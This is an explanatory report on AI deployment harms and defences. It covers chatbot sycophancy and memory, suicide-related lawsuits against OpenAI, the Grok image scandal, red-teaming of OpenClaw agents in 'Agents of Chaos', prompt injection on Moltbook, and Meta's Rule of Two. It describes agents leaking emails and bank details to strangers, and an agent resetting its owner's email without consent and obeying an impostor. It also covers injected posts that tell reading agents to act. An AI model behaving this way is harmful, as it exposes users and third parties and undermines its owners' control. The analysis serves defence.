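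Llama became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, when given an invented conversation with no personal history in it, so part of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Deleting what a chatbot has stored about a user would therefore not remove all the extra agreement in a long chat.

The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a model can use memory without becoming more agreeable, though the study doesn't identify what made that model different. All five models are also old by late-2026 standards. A judge's ratings of advice don't show that the advice harmed anyone, but the study shows that testing a model on isolated questions can miss sycophancy that appears once the model has information about the user.

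The researchers also examined political explanations, this time with two models. Participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model had worked them out, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some users might welcome that as personalisation, but few people want advice that hides their mistakes.

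### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

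This was a failure of training, and a separate filter could in principle have caught the resulting answers. But OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that August, these shares come to about 490,000 people in the first group and just over a million in each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

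These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, since many of these people may have been unwell before they used it. The estimates are also uncertain because such messages are rare. OpenAI put the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts at 0.05%. A detector that found every such message but wrongly flagged 0.1% of all others would raise about two false alarms for every correct one.

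### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published its August statement on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April 2025. According to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents.

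Adam's family also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

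Both counts could be accurate. A reply that recommends a hotline would pass a check of that reply alone, even if it was the hundredth such reply and the conversation continued. If the complaint is accurate about the 377 messages, the system had detected the danger, and better detection alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI would also have needed a rule for when to end the conversation or bring in another person.

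The legal claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that, in their strict liability claim, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Lawyers for other families make memory part of the alleged defect. Their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details" among the features they say fostered psychological dependency.

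No court appears to have ruled on any of these allegations by early December 2026. The February order joined the Raine case with 11 others for shared pretrial work, which the Raines had opposed. In August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that another four people's cases followed on 14 October, and that their lawyers expected the cases to join the same proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that day. They allege, among other things, that the company used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

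### Chatbot use and loneliness

Experiments can measure effects on ordinary users, not just the worst outcomes that lead to lawsuits. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week study of 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text or voice version and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

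In the study's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. For instance, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent.

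Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have been better off without one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with Replika, a companion app, and others to play word games instead. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups in social health or relationships. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more.

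These studies provide little evidence that a few weeks of chatbot use harms the average person. They also provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day during a crisis, because a sample of this size would include very few of them. Neither study compared a chatbot with persistent memory to an otherwise identical one without it.

### Detecting distress over time

OpenAI has mainly responded by improving individual answers. Clinicians compared the models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations designed to be difficult. However, across the clinicians' reviews, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77%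 of the time, which limits how precisely such improvements can be measured.

Better answers still don't help if the warning sign appeared in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries". When a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or violence, a specialised model writes a short factual note that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. The summaries resemble the checklist that Isak and Dressman proposed for catching attackers who split up their work, though here the person at risk is usually the user.

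In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the share of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe answers remained. Reviewers rated the notes' factual accuracy at 4.34 out of 5, so some notes may contain errors, which could lead ChatGPT to treat a novelist as suicidal. OpenAI found no loss of quality in everyday chats.

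Safety summaries may reduce harm by linking conversations. Memory lets a model flatter a user more effectively, but it also lets the model recognise a crisis that began in another conversation. OpenAI has tried to separate these uses by keeping the summaries out of ordinary personalisation. The summaries can work even when a user has turned memory off, which is good for safety but means the user can't completely separate one conversation from the next.

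### Breaks and temporary chats

Reminders and temporary chats interrupt the interaction without requiring anyone to evaluate the answers. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but users can dismiss the suggestion. Even if they stop, memory can carry the same beliefs into the next day's chat. A break would be more effective if the new conversation began without the old context. OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence on whether its reminders change how people use ChatGPT or how they feel.

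Temporary chats offer only a partly fresh start. They never create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects the "Unpersonalized" option before starting. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may still use safety information from outside the chat. Temporary chats suit someone who wants a second opinion that isn't influenced by their earlier account of events. They are a weak safeguard for someone with a delusion, who has little reason to choose a chat that leaves out their earlier conversations about a supposed discovery.

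California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

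The law thus combines moderation with a mild interruption, but lets the child keep talking to the chatbot. A teenager who talks for two hours every night might never see the three-hour reminder. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those figures will show how often the systems responded to apparent distress, but not whether the users recovered or came to harm.

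### Character.AI's ban for under-18s

Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, went much further and announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

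In October 2024, the lawyers behind the California petition filed what they describe as the first wrongful death suit against an AI company, with Character.AI as a defendant. Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), so the case ended without a court deciding whether the chatbot had caused a death.

Ending open-ended chat removes the link that lets this kind of harm build up. It works even when each answer looks harmless, and without software having to recognise a child in distress, but the company must know which users are children. Character.AI therefore introduced age checks, which face the same trouble with 17- and 18-year-olds that Roblox has at its age boundaries. OpenAI chose to keep teenagers on ChatGPT with stronger protections, but it also needs to know their ages. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of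 AI* (2025) describes a planned system to predict whether a user is under 18.

There appears to be no public evidence on whether Character.AI's ban reduced self-harm or dependence, or on how many teenagers moved to other chatbots. Such displacement is likely to be a serious problem. Members of a closed Reddit forum could not easily move elsewhere as a group, but a lonely teenager needs only one other app to start a similar conversation, possibly from a company with weaker safeguards. The new chatbot would at least start without the old one's memories, unless the teenager described the relationship again.

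The ban was also a loss for teenagers who used the characters harmlessly or found them comforting. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the improvement. A week is also too short to rule out dependence later on. Still, losing the chatbot could harm a teenager with nobody else to talk to, and an abrupt end may be hardest on those who were most attached.

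A similar ban for adults would be hard to justify on this evidence, because it would take a useful product away from hundreds of millions of people to protect a small share of them. Keeping safety notes on a user between conversations is a more proportionate response, if the company acts on them. The case for a ban is stronger for children, but it is based more on caution than on measured benefit. A middle course would let teenagers keep a chatbot but limit how long one conversation can run and how much personal history carries over to the next. Parents can already manage some memory settings on linked ChatGPT accounts, but nobody seems to have tested whether this protects teenagers.

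## One assistant among many people, as with Grok on X

In a private chat, a chatbot's answers mainly affect the person who asks for them. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also has an account on his social network X, where anyone can mention it under another person's post and get a public reply. Around New Year 2026, users mentioned it under photographs of women and children and told it to remove the clothes from the people pictured. Those people did not have to use Grok or even know about it.

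In 2016, when X was still called Twitter, Microsoft launched a chatbot there called Tay and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

### A photo editor that anyone could call

Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos, including by undressing people or posing them sexually. A user could reply to a photo, mention Grok and describe the change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Every user could therefore ask Grok to alter any photo they could see on the site.

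The person in the photo could see the edited image, as could their friends, colleagues and followers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* quotes a woman who told the BBC she felt "humiliated" after people repeatedly used Grok to undress her.

Onlookers could also read the request that produced a picture and try it under another photo. The reproduction number, R, applies to this copying too. In an invented example, if 1,000 people see a picture and one in 500 of them asks Grok for a similar one, each picture leads to two more. If Grok sends the picture only to the person who asked, nobody else sees it and R through this route is 0. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the real requests were copies. Attention from Musk may also have encouraged people. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex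 Allegations*, reports that Musk first responded by laughing at the images.

### Counting the images

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It used AI to help classify them. In the sample, 12,995 images (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to about three million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

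The two estimates are closer than their totals suggest, because the CCDH's figure includes men and children as well as women. Its count of women alone was just under two million, over a slightly longer period. With a sample this large, sampling error would move the CCDH's total by only about 30,000 either way. Classification errors could change it much more. If a tenth of the pictures labelled as sexualised were not sexualised, the estimate would fall by 300,000.

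The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. It extrapolated this figure from about 100 pictures in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The category covers images that probably show children, and a court might not find all of them illegal. Neither group's total counts victims, since one person may appear in many images and some images may show people who don't exist.

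Even so, the CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. No team of human reviewers could have checked them before they appeared, so any effective check had to be automatic. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### What X restricted

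X first responded in early January, when its safety account warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The Grok account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards", although a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what its company is doing. The company then restricted who could ask for edits, what Grok would make, and where.

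| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users could use the feature | Paying users could ask for the same edits |
| 14 January | Technical limits on edits that undress people | The separate Grok app reportedly still made them |
| Mid-January | X said it would stop such edits of real people where they are illegal | Places where the law allows them |

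The limit to paying users changed the topology without changing what Grok could produce. It may have slowed the copying. In the example above, if only one viewer in twenty had a paid account, R would fall from 2 to 0.1. A payment record also makes a user easier to trace. But the CCDH's count ends on the day the limit began, so it can't show whether requests fell.

X's limits of 14 January restricted Grok's outputs, but only for the Grok account on X. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" the next day, while Engadget reported that the standalone app was still undressing real people. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recounts a later Reuters finding that Grok generated sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes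 sexuels non consentis* (2026), a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly.

These tests prove that the output rule sometimes failed, but they don't show how often. The dozens of images in June also can't be compared with the millions in January, because Wired was looking for examples, while the earlier studies estimated the total Grok had posted. Some of the images Wired found may also predate the restrictions.

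### The public reply and the missing output rule

We can separate the two causes by imagining a change to each one alone. If Grok had sent every edited picture privately to the person who asked for it, victims would not have been humiliated by seeing the pictures under their own posts, and onlookers would have had nothing to copy. But the pictures would still have existed, and the people who asked for them could have shared them.

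Several court cases concern this kind of harm, including two over abuse that doesn't require a public reply. Harrison Dupré describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers made sexual images of one of them from school yearbook and homecoming photos and spread them online. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that xAI has sued a South Carolina man who faces charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he used Grok to create child sexual abuse material.

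If Grok had kept replying publicly but had reliably refused to undress real people, both on X and in its app, there would have been no pictures to see, copy or share. The requests would still have been visible and could have been insulting, but this rule would have prevented much more of the harm than making replies private. It would also have had little downside, because few legitimate users need a tool that undresses people in photographs. Moderation works best when the harm is visible in a single image, as it is here.

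The public reply still made things worse because it let people abuse a stranger with a few words, without saving the photo or opening another app, and gave them an audience. X could have allowed only the person who posted a photo to call Grok under it. This would have stopped casual abuse, but a determined user could still have saved the photo and posted it again, much as WhatsApp users save and resend pictures to escape the forwarding counter.

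Making the images public also had a benefit. Victims could find out what people had done to their photos, researchers could sample the images, and Ofcom opened an investigation within two weeks of the launch. This would probably have taken longer if Grok had sent the images privately.

### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, which stopped harmless uses as well as the harmful edits. Ofcom began its formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block the site in the UK. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, is also investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

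By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International reports that Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and users who had not verified their age. Before ruling against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. Her argument is persuasive because much of the danger came from connecting Grok to X. Reviewing only X's posts, or only Grok's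 private answers, could miss what happened when anybody could use Grok on X's posts.

A European ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December, targets the making of such images. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November, alleging that it had misled consumers about Grok's safety. None of the regulators appears to have issued a final decision on the January images.

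### Whose instructions count, and who may see what

An assistant with several users has to determine whose instructions count and who may see which information. When one person talks to a chatbot alone, the answer to both is usually that person. On X, Grok followed instructions from whoever mentioned it, and the person in the photo had no say.

The rule for the second problem is that a reply may include information only if everyone who will read the reply is allowed to know it. Suppose Ana has told an assistant that she is looking for a new job, and she is happy for Ben to know but not their manager. The assistant can mention her search in a chat with Ana and Ben, but not once their manager joins. Adding a reader can only reduce what the assistant may say. In a public thread, it may include only information that anyone is allowed to know.

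The assistant can follow this rule by judging each reply, which takes a good understanding of what people consider private. Alternatively, its designers can keep private information out of shared conversations, so the assistant has none to reveal.

### ChatGPT's group chats and shared projects

OpenAI chose the second approach for ChatGPT's group chats. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced them on 13 November as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, OpenAI began extending them to users worldwide. A user could invite up to 20 people by sending a link. ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply, and any member could call on it by name.

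ChatGPT did not use personal memory in these groups or create new memories from them. If Ana had discussed her job search in a private chat, ChatGPT could not bring it up in the group, however cleverly someone asked. But it also could not use helpful information from private chats, such as a member's food allergy when the group was choosing a restaurant.

Members could still share private material by mistake. If a user added someone to an existing private chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation into a new group, including everything the user had written before the invitation. The original chat stayed separate.

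Group chats also differed from threads on X in that people had to accept an invitation, could see who else was present and could leave. ChatGPT could make images from members' profile photos, which resembles what Grok did, but members had chosen to show those photos to the group. If anyone under 18 used the chat, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everybody, which settled one possible conflict between users in favor of the most protective setting.

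These limits dealt with privacy better than with the question of whose wishes the assistant should follow. Members could set custom instructions for the group, but keeping memory out doesn't settle what the assistant should do when two members want opposite things. Such conflicts matter more when the assistant can spend money or delete files than when it is helping friends plan dinner.

OpenAI has published no figures on leaks or misuse in ChatGPT group chats. On 9 July 2026, it stopped letting users create or join them. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives simplifying the product as the reason, so the closure is not evidence that the design was unsafe.

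ChatGPT users can still share a space through shared projects, which collect chats and files on one subject. These too exclude members' personal memories, and project owners can't change this. But ChatGPT can draw on any chat or file in the project when answering any member. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, members with chat access can read and use everything in the project, while those with edit access can also change its files and its instructions to ChatGPT. The software enforces these access levels, so ChatGPT doesn't have to infer from the conversation who may change the instructions.

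### Agents with an owner and many visitors

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had to work this out for themselves. The study invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source system for running a personal AI assistant. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual computer, an email account and files that served as lasting memory. It could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a group-chat service. The other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server.

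The paper presents 11 main cases, nearly all failures, and five more in which agents resisted an attack. In nine of the 11, the problem began with someone other than the agent's owner. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often such agents fail.

The agents did most of what strangers asked if it looked harmless. Two of them, Doug and Mira, listed and moved files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Another researcher told a third agent, Ash, that he urgently needed some information, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for their contents, Ash sent him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

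An agent called Jarvis managed a fictional owner's mailbox. It refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number contained in one email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number and bank details.

Much of this would have been hard to stop with output filters. The same list of email subjects is a normal answer if the owner asks for it and a leak if a stranger does. A filter could detect a Social Security number, but unless it had information about the recipient, it would block the owner too. With Grok's images, by contrast, a filter could usually detect the problem from the picture and the request.

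Ash also misjudged who could read its messages. It said it would reply to one researcher "silently via email only" while posting about the matter in a public Discord channel. The same researcher had asked Ash to keep a secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup, and did so once she approved. Its owner had not agreed to this and had to set up the email again. The reset did not delete the email containing the secret, which was still in the account on the provider's website.

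Keeping conversations apart helped one attacker. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the false name. Ash deleted its memory and settings files and let the researcher reassign administrator access. ChatGPT's separation of private and group chats protects information, but an impostor can try again in a new channel if the agent has no record there of the first attempt.

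Another researcher gained influence over Ash through a shared document. The two wrote a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the text and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

### Where the agents resisted

The agents did better when a request looked harmful no matter who made it. One refused to post a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents, even when the researcher put similar instructions in an image. It also rejected more than 14 attempts to unlock restricted answers with invented administrator tags. Another agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis, which had given away the bank details, refused to change the account number in the stored email, although it was technically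 able to.

Doug also became suspicious when the researcher who had been asking for files asked for one more to be moved. Mira had agreed to the same request. After the two agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was following a pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying. In this instance, the link between the agents made them safer.

A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the same Discord account that the email said was stolen. If the account really had been stolen, the thief would have given the same reassuring answer, and the real owner could not have convinced them.

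Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable picture of whom an agent serves, whom it is talking to and who else its actions may affect. Without one, they write, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the OpenClaw software was immature and often malfunctioned, so current agents may make fewer of these mistakes. Better judgement would help, but an agent also needs trustworthy information about who is speaking.

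The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions, which would make false display names less effective. A stronger measure would be to have software outside the model check the sender's account before the agent can run a command or open the mailbox. This would work even if the model were fooled. The software would have to distinguish between kinds of request, because an assistant that ignored everyone except its owner couldn't arrange a meeting with anyone else. It might let a stranger propose a time but not list the owner's emails.

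Such a check does not rule out prompt injection. The owner's request for a summary of the inbox is legitimate, but the agent has to read what strangers have written, and language models take in instructions and other text in the same form.

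## Moltbook and agents that read strangers' messages

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people watch, opened on 27 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. *Moltbook Anatomy*, by altsoph, says that Matt Schlicht created it for agents that run on OpenClaw. The assistants that Shapira and colleagues tested also ran on OpenClaw, but they dealt with 20 invited researchers, while an agent on Moltbook read posts from anyone who could open an account.

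To join Moltbook, a person set up an agent, gave it instructions and claimed its account through their own X account. The agent could then read and post without help. Zenity, a security company, says a built-in "heartbeat" task fetched strangers' new posts every 30 minutes by default, and the agent processed them without a person checking them first.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the agents could also access their owners' files, run commands on their computers, and use websites where the owners were already logged in. This gave any stranger on Moltbook a possible route to an owner's computer through the agent. Moltbook could delete a dangerous post, but only the owner could revoke the agent's access to their files.

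Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. The forum was still active that summer. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) collected about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July and found that most exchanges in the comments were one-way.

### Who was posting

By 31 January, in its first week, Moltbook reported about 1.5 million agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, about an eighth of the number Moltbook had reported.

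De Marzo and colleagues found many of the same patterns on Moltbook as in human communities. A few agents produced much of the activity, a few posts attracted much of the attention, and interest in each post faded with time. Unlike in human communities, upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. These patterns don't show that the agents acted on their own, because people steering groups of bots could produce them too.

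Even fewer agents participated regularly. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) found 181,585 agents that had posted or commented by mid-June, but only 30,076 that had run on a regular schedule and written at least ten items. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 3,479 authors over 15 days in April and May. The most active tenth wrote 78.1% of the posts, and the busiest account posted about once every 3.4 minutes.

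### How common prompt injection was

The most widely repeated estimate is that 2.6% of Moltbook posts contained prompt injection, meaning instructions intended to manipulate the agents that read them. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found 506 that contained such instructions. A typical example told "AI agents reading this" to upvote the post and follow an account. A single account wrote 60 of the 506 posts, and nearly all 60 were identical.

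The figure counts attempts, and Riegler and Gautam did not measure how many agents obeyed. It also covers only the forum's first three or four days, which may not be typical of later months.

Other studies give higher figures because they counted more kinds of content. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) classed 12.8% of the material it collected from the first 12 days as adversarial. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found toxic, manipulative or malicious material in 18.28% of posts, including attempts to collect passwords and get agents to install untrusted software. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of posts contained instructions another agent might act on, but it searched for commands and links, so it would also count harmless installation tips.

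*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) classified nine days of attacks by method. Social engineering, or deceiving an agent as a fraudster would deceive a person, made up 31.9% of attacks, and prompt injection only 3.7%. The 2.6% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of crude injection in the first days but a poor estimate of all manipulation attempts.

A filter, which Riegler and Gautam recommended, could easily have caught 60 copies of the same hidden command. A persuasive post with a link is harder to catch because it looks much like an ordinary post. The Decoder reports that Zenity tested such posts on the live forum by linking to a website it controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent installations had visited the site. In Zenity's laboratory tests, posts that told a story worked, while crude injections did not.

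Zenity's test proves that a stranger's post could cause an agent on somebody else's computer to act with no person involved. It doesn't prove that the same agents would have handed over a password, because the site only recorded visits and opening a link is normal behaviour for an agent.

### The exposed database

Schlicht said that he had not written a single line of Moltbook's code and had left that to AI. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found a key in the website's public code that gave anyone full access to its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was inside:

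- 1.5 million authentication tokens, each of which let its holder take over an agent's account
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing passwords for other services, such as keys to OpenAI accounts

Anyone with the key could also change posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. An attacker could therefore have hidden instructions in a popular post that thousands of agents were already reading, instead of having to attract readers. This made the database itself a hub, connected to every agent that used the site.

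Moltbook closed the last of the security holes a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Its first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables but still let them edit posts. Wiz did not report that anyone had used the access to do harm.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register, and people could post as "agents" by sending it a simple request.

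### Measured harm and alarm

Moltbook alarmed many people in its first week. In Fortune (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenClaw "basically a weaponized aerosol" and warned of "chatbot transmitted disease". One widely noticed manifesto on the site called for a "total purge" of humanity and had more than 65,000 upvotes.

An upvote count means little on a site where one person can register any number of agents. No one knows whether an agent wrote the manifesto unprompted, its owner asked for it, or a person wrote it and posted it under an agent's name. A researcher at Tenable, another security company, posed as an agent on the forum, and nobody seemed to notice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public posts alone can't show how much the agents decided for themselves. All 11 owners whom Lai and colleagues interviewed had configured their agents themselves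 and given them guidance or source material.

The manifesto was also unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues found 21 times as much pro-human sentiment as anti-human sentiment.

The best-documented harm was the exposure of the tokens, email addresses and private messages, which resulted from an ordinary security mistake and could have happened on a forum for people. There is much less evidence that agents infected one another. The Tenable researcher received replies urging him to run an installation command and to share a cryptocurrency wallet, and he considered the risk of injection real. But Tenable saw nothing to suggest attackers were taking over agents in bulk. Nobody appears to have counted the agents that malicious posts compromised.

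George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that the agents' talk with each other was "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)", but still a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about. That seems about right. The posts are poor evidence of agents' goals, but the agents had access to their owners' files while reading a steady supply of text from strangers, which was a real weakness whether or not anyone exploited it.

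### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is partly a problem of what an agent is connected to, although people usually describe it as a failure of the model. Jing and colleagues argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often have the same cause, a loss of isolation at a boundary. A malicious post can do serious damage only if the agent that reads it can also reach something valuable.

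Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", set out the dangerous combination in June 2025. The "lethal trifecta", as Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls it, consists of:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data

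An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out, and this kind of theft requires every one of those steps.

Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses 5% of injections and an attacker posts 50 versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50), assuming the misses are independent. Tests in 2025 and 2026 generally found that filters were fragile as the only defence, especially against attacks they had not been built to recognise.

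### The Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025, four months before it bought Moltbook, Meta published a design rule based partly on the trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It allows an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
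- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because changing state includes deleting files or making payments. An agent that can read strangers' posts and delete its owner's email, but can't send anything, doesn't meet Willison's conditions for theft, though it has all three of Meta's properties. A malicious post could still get it to empty the mailbox.

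Suppose Leila has an assistant that reads her inbox, answers routine messages and checks Moltbook for tips. Someone posts instructions there for agents to forward any password-reset emails to a certain address. Her assistant has the complete trifecta and breaks the Rule of Two. She can fix this by removing any one of the three properties.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What Leila loses |
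|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted text | It reads email only from senders she trusts, and no forum | Help with messages from strangers, and the tips |
| B: private data | It reads the forum from a separate computer, without her mailbox or accounts | All help with her email |
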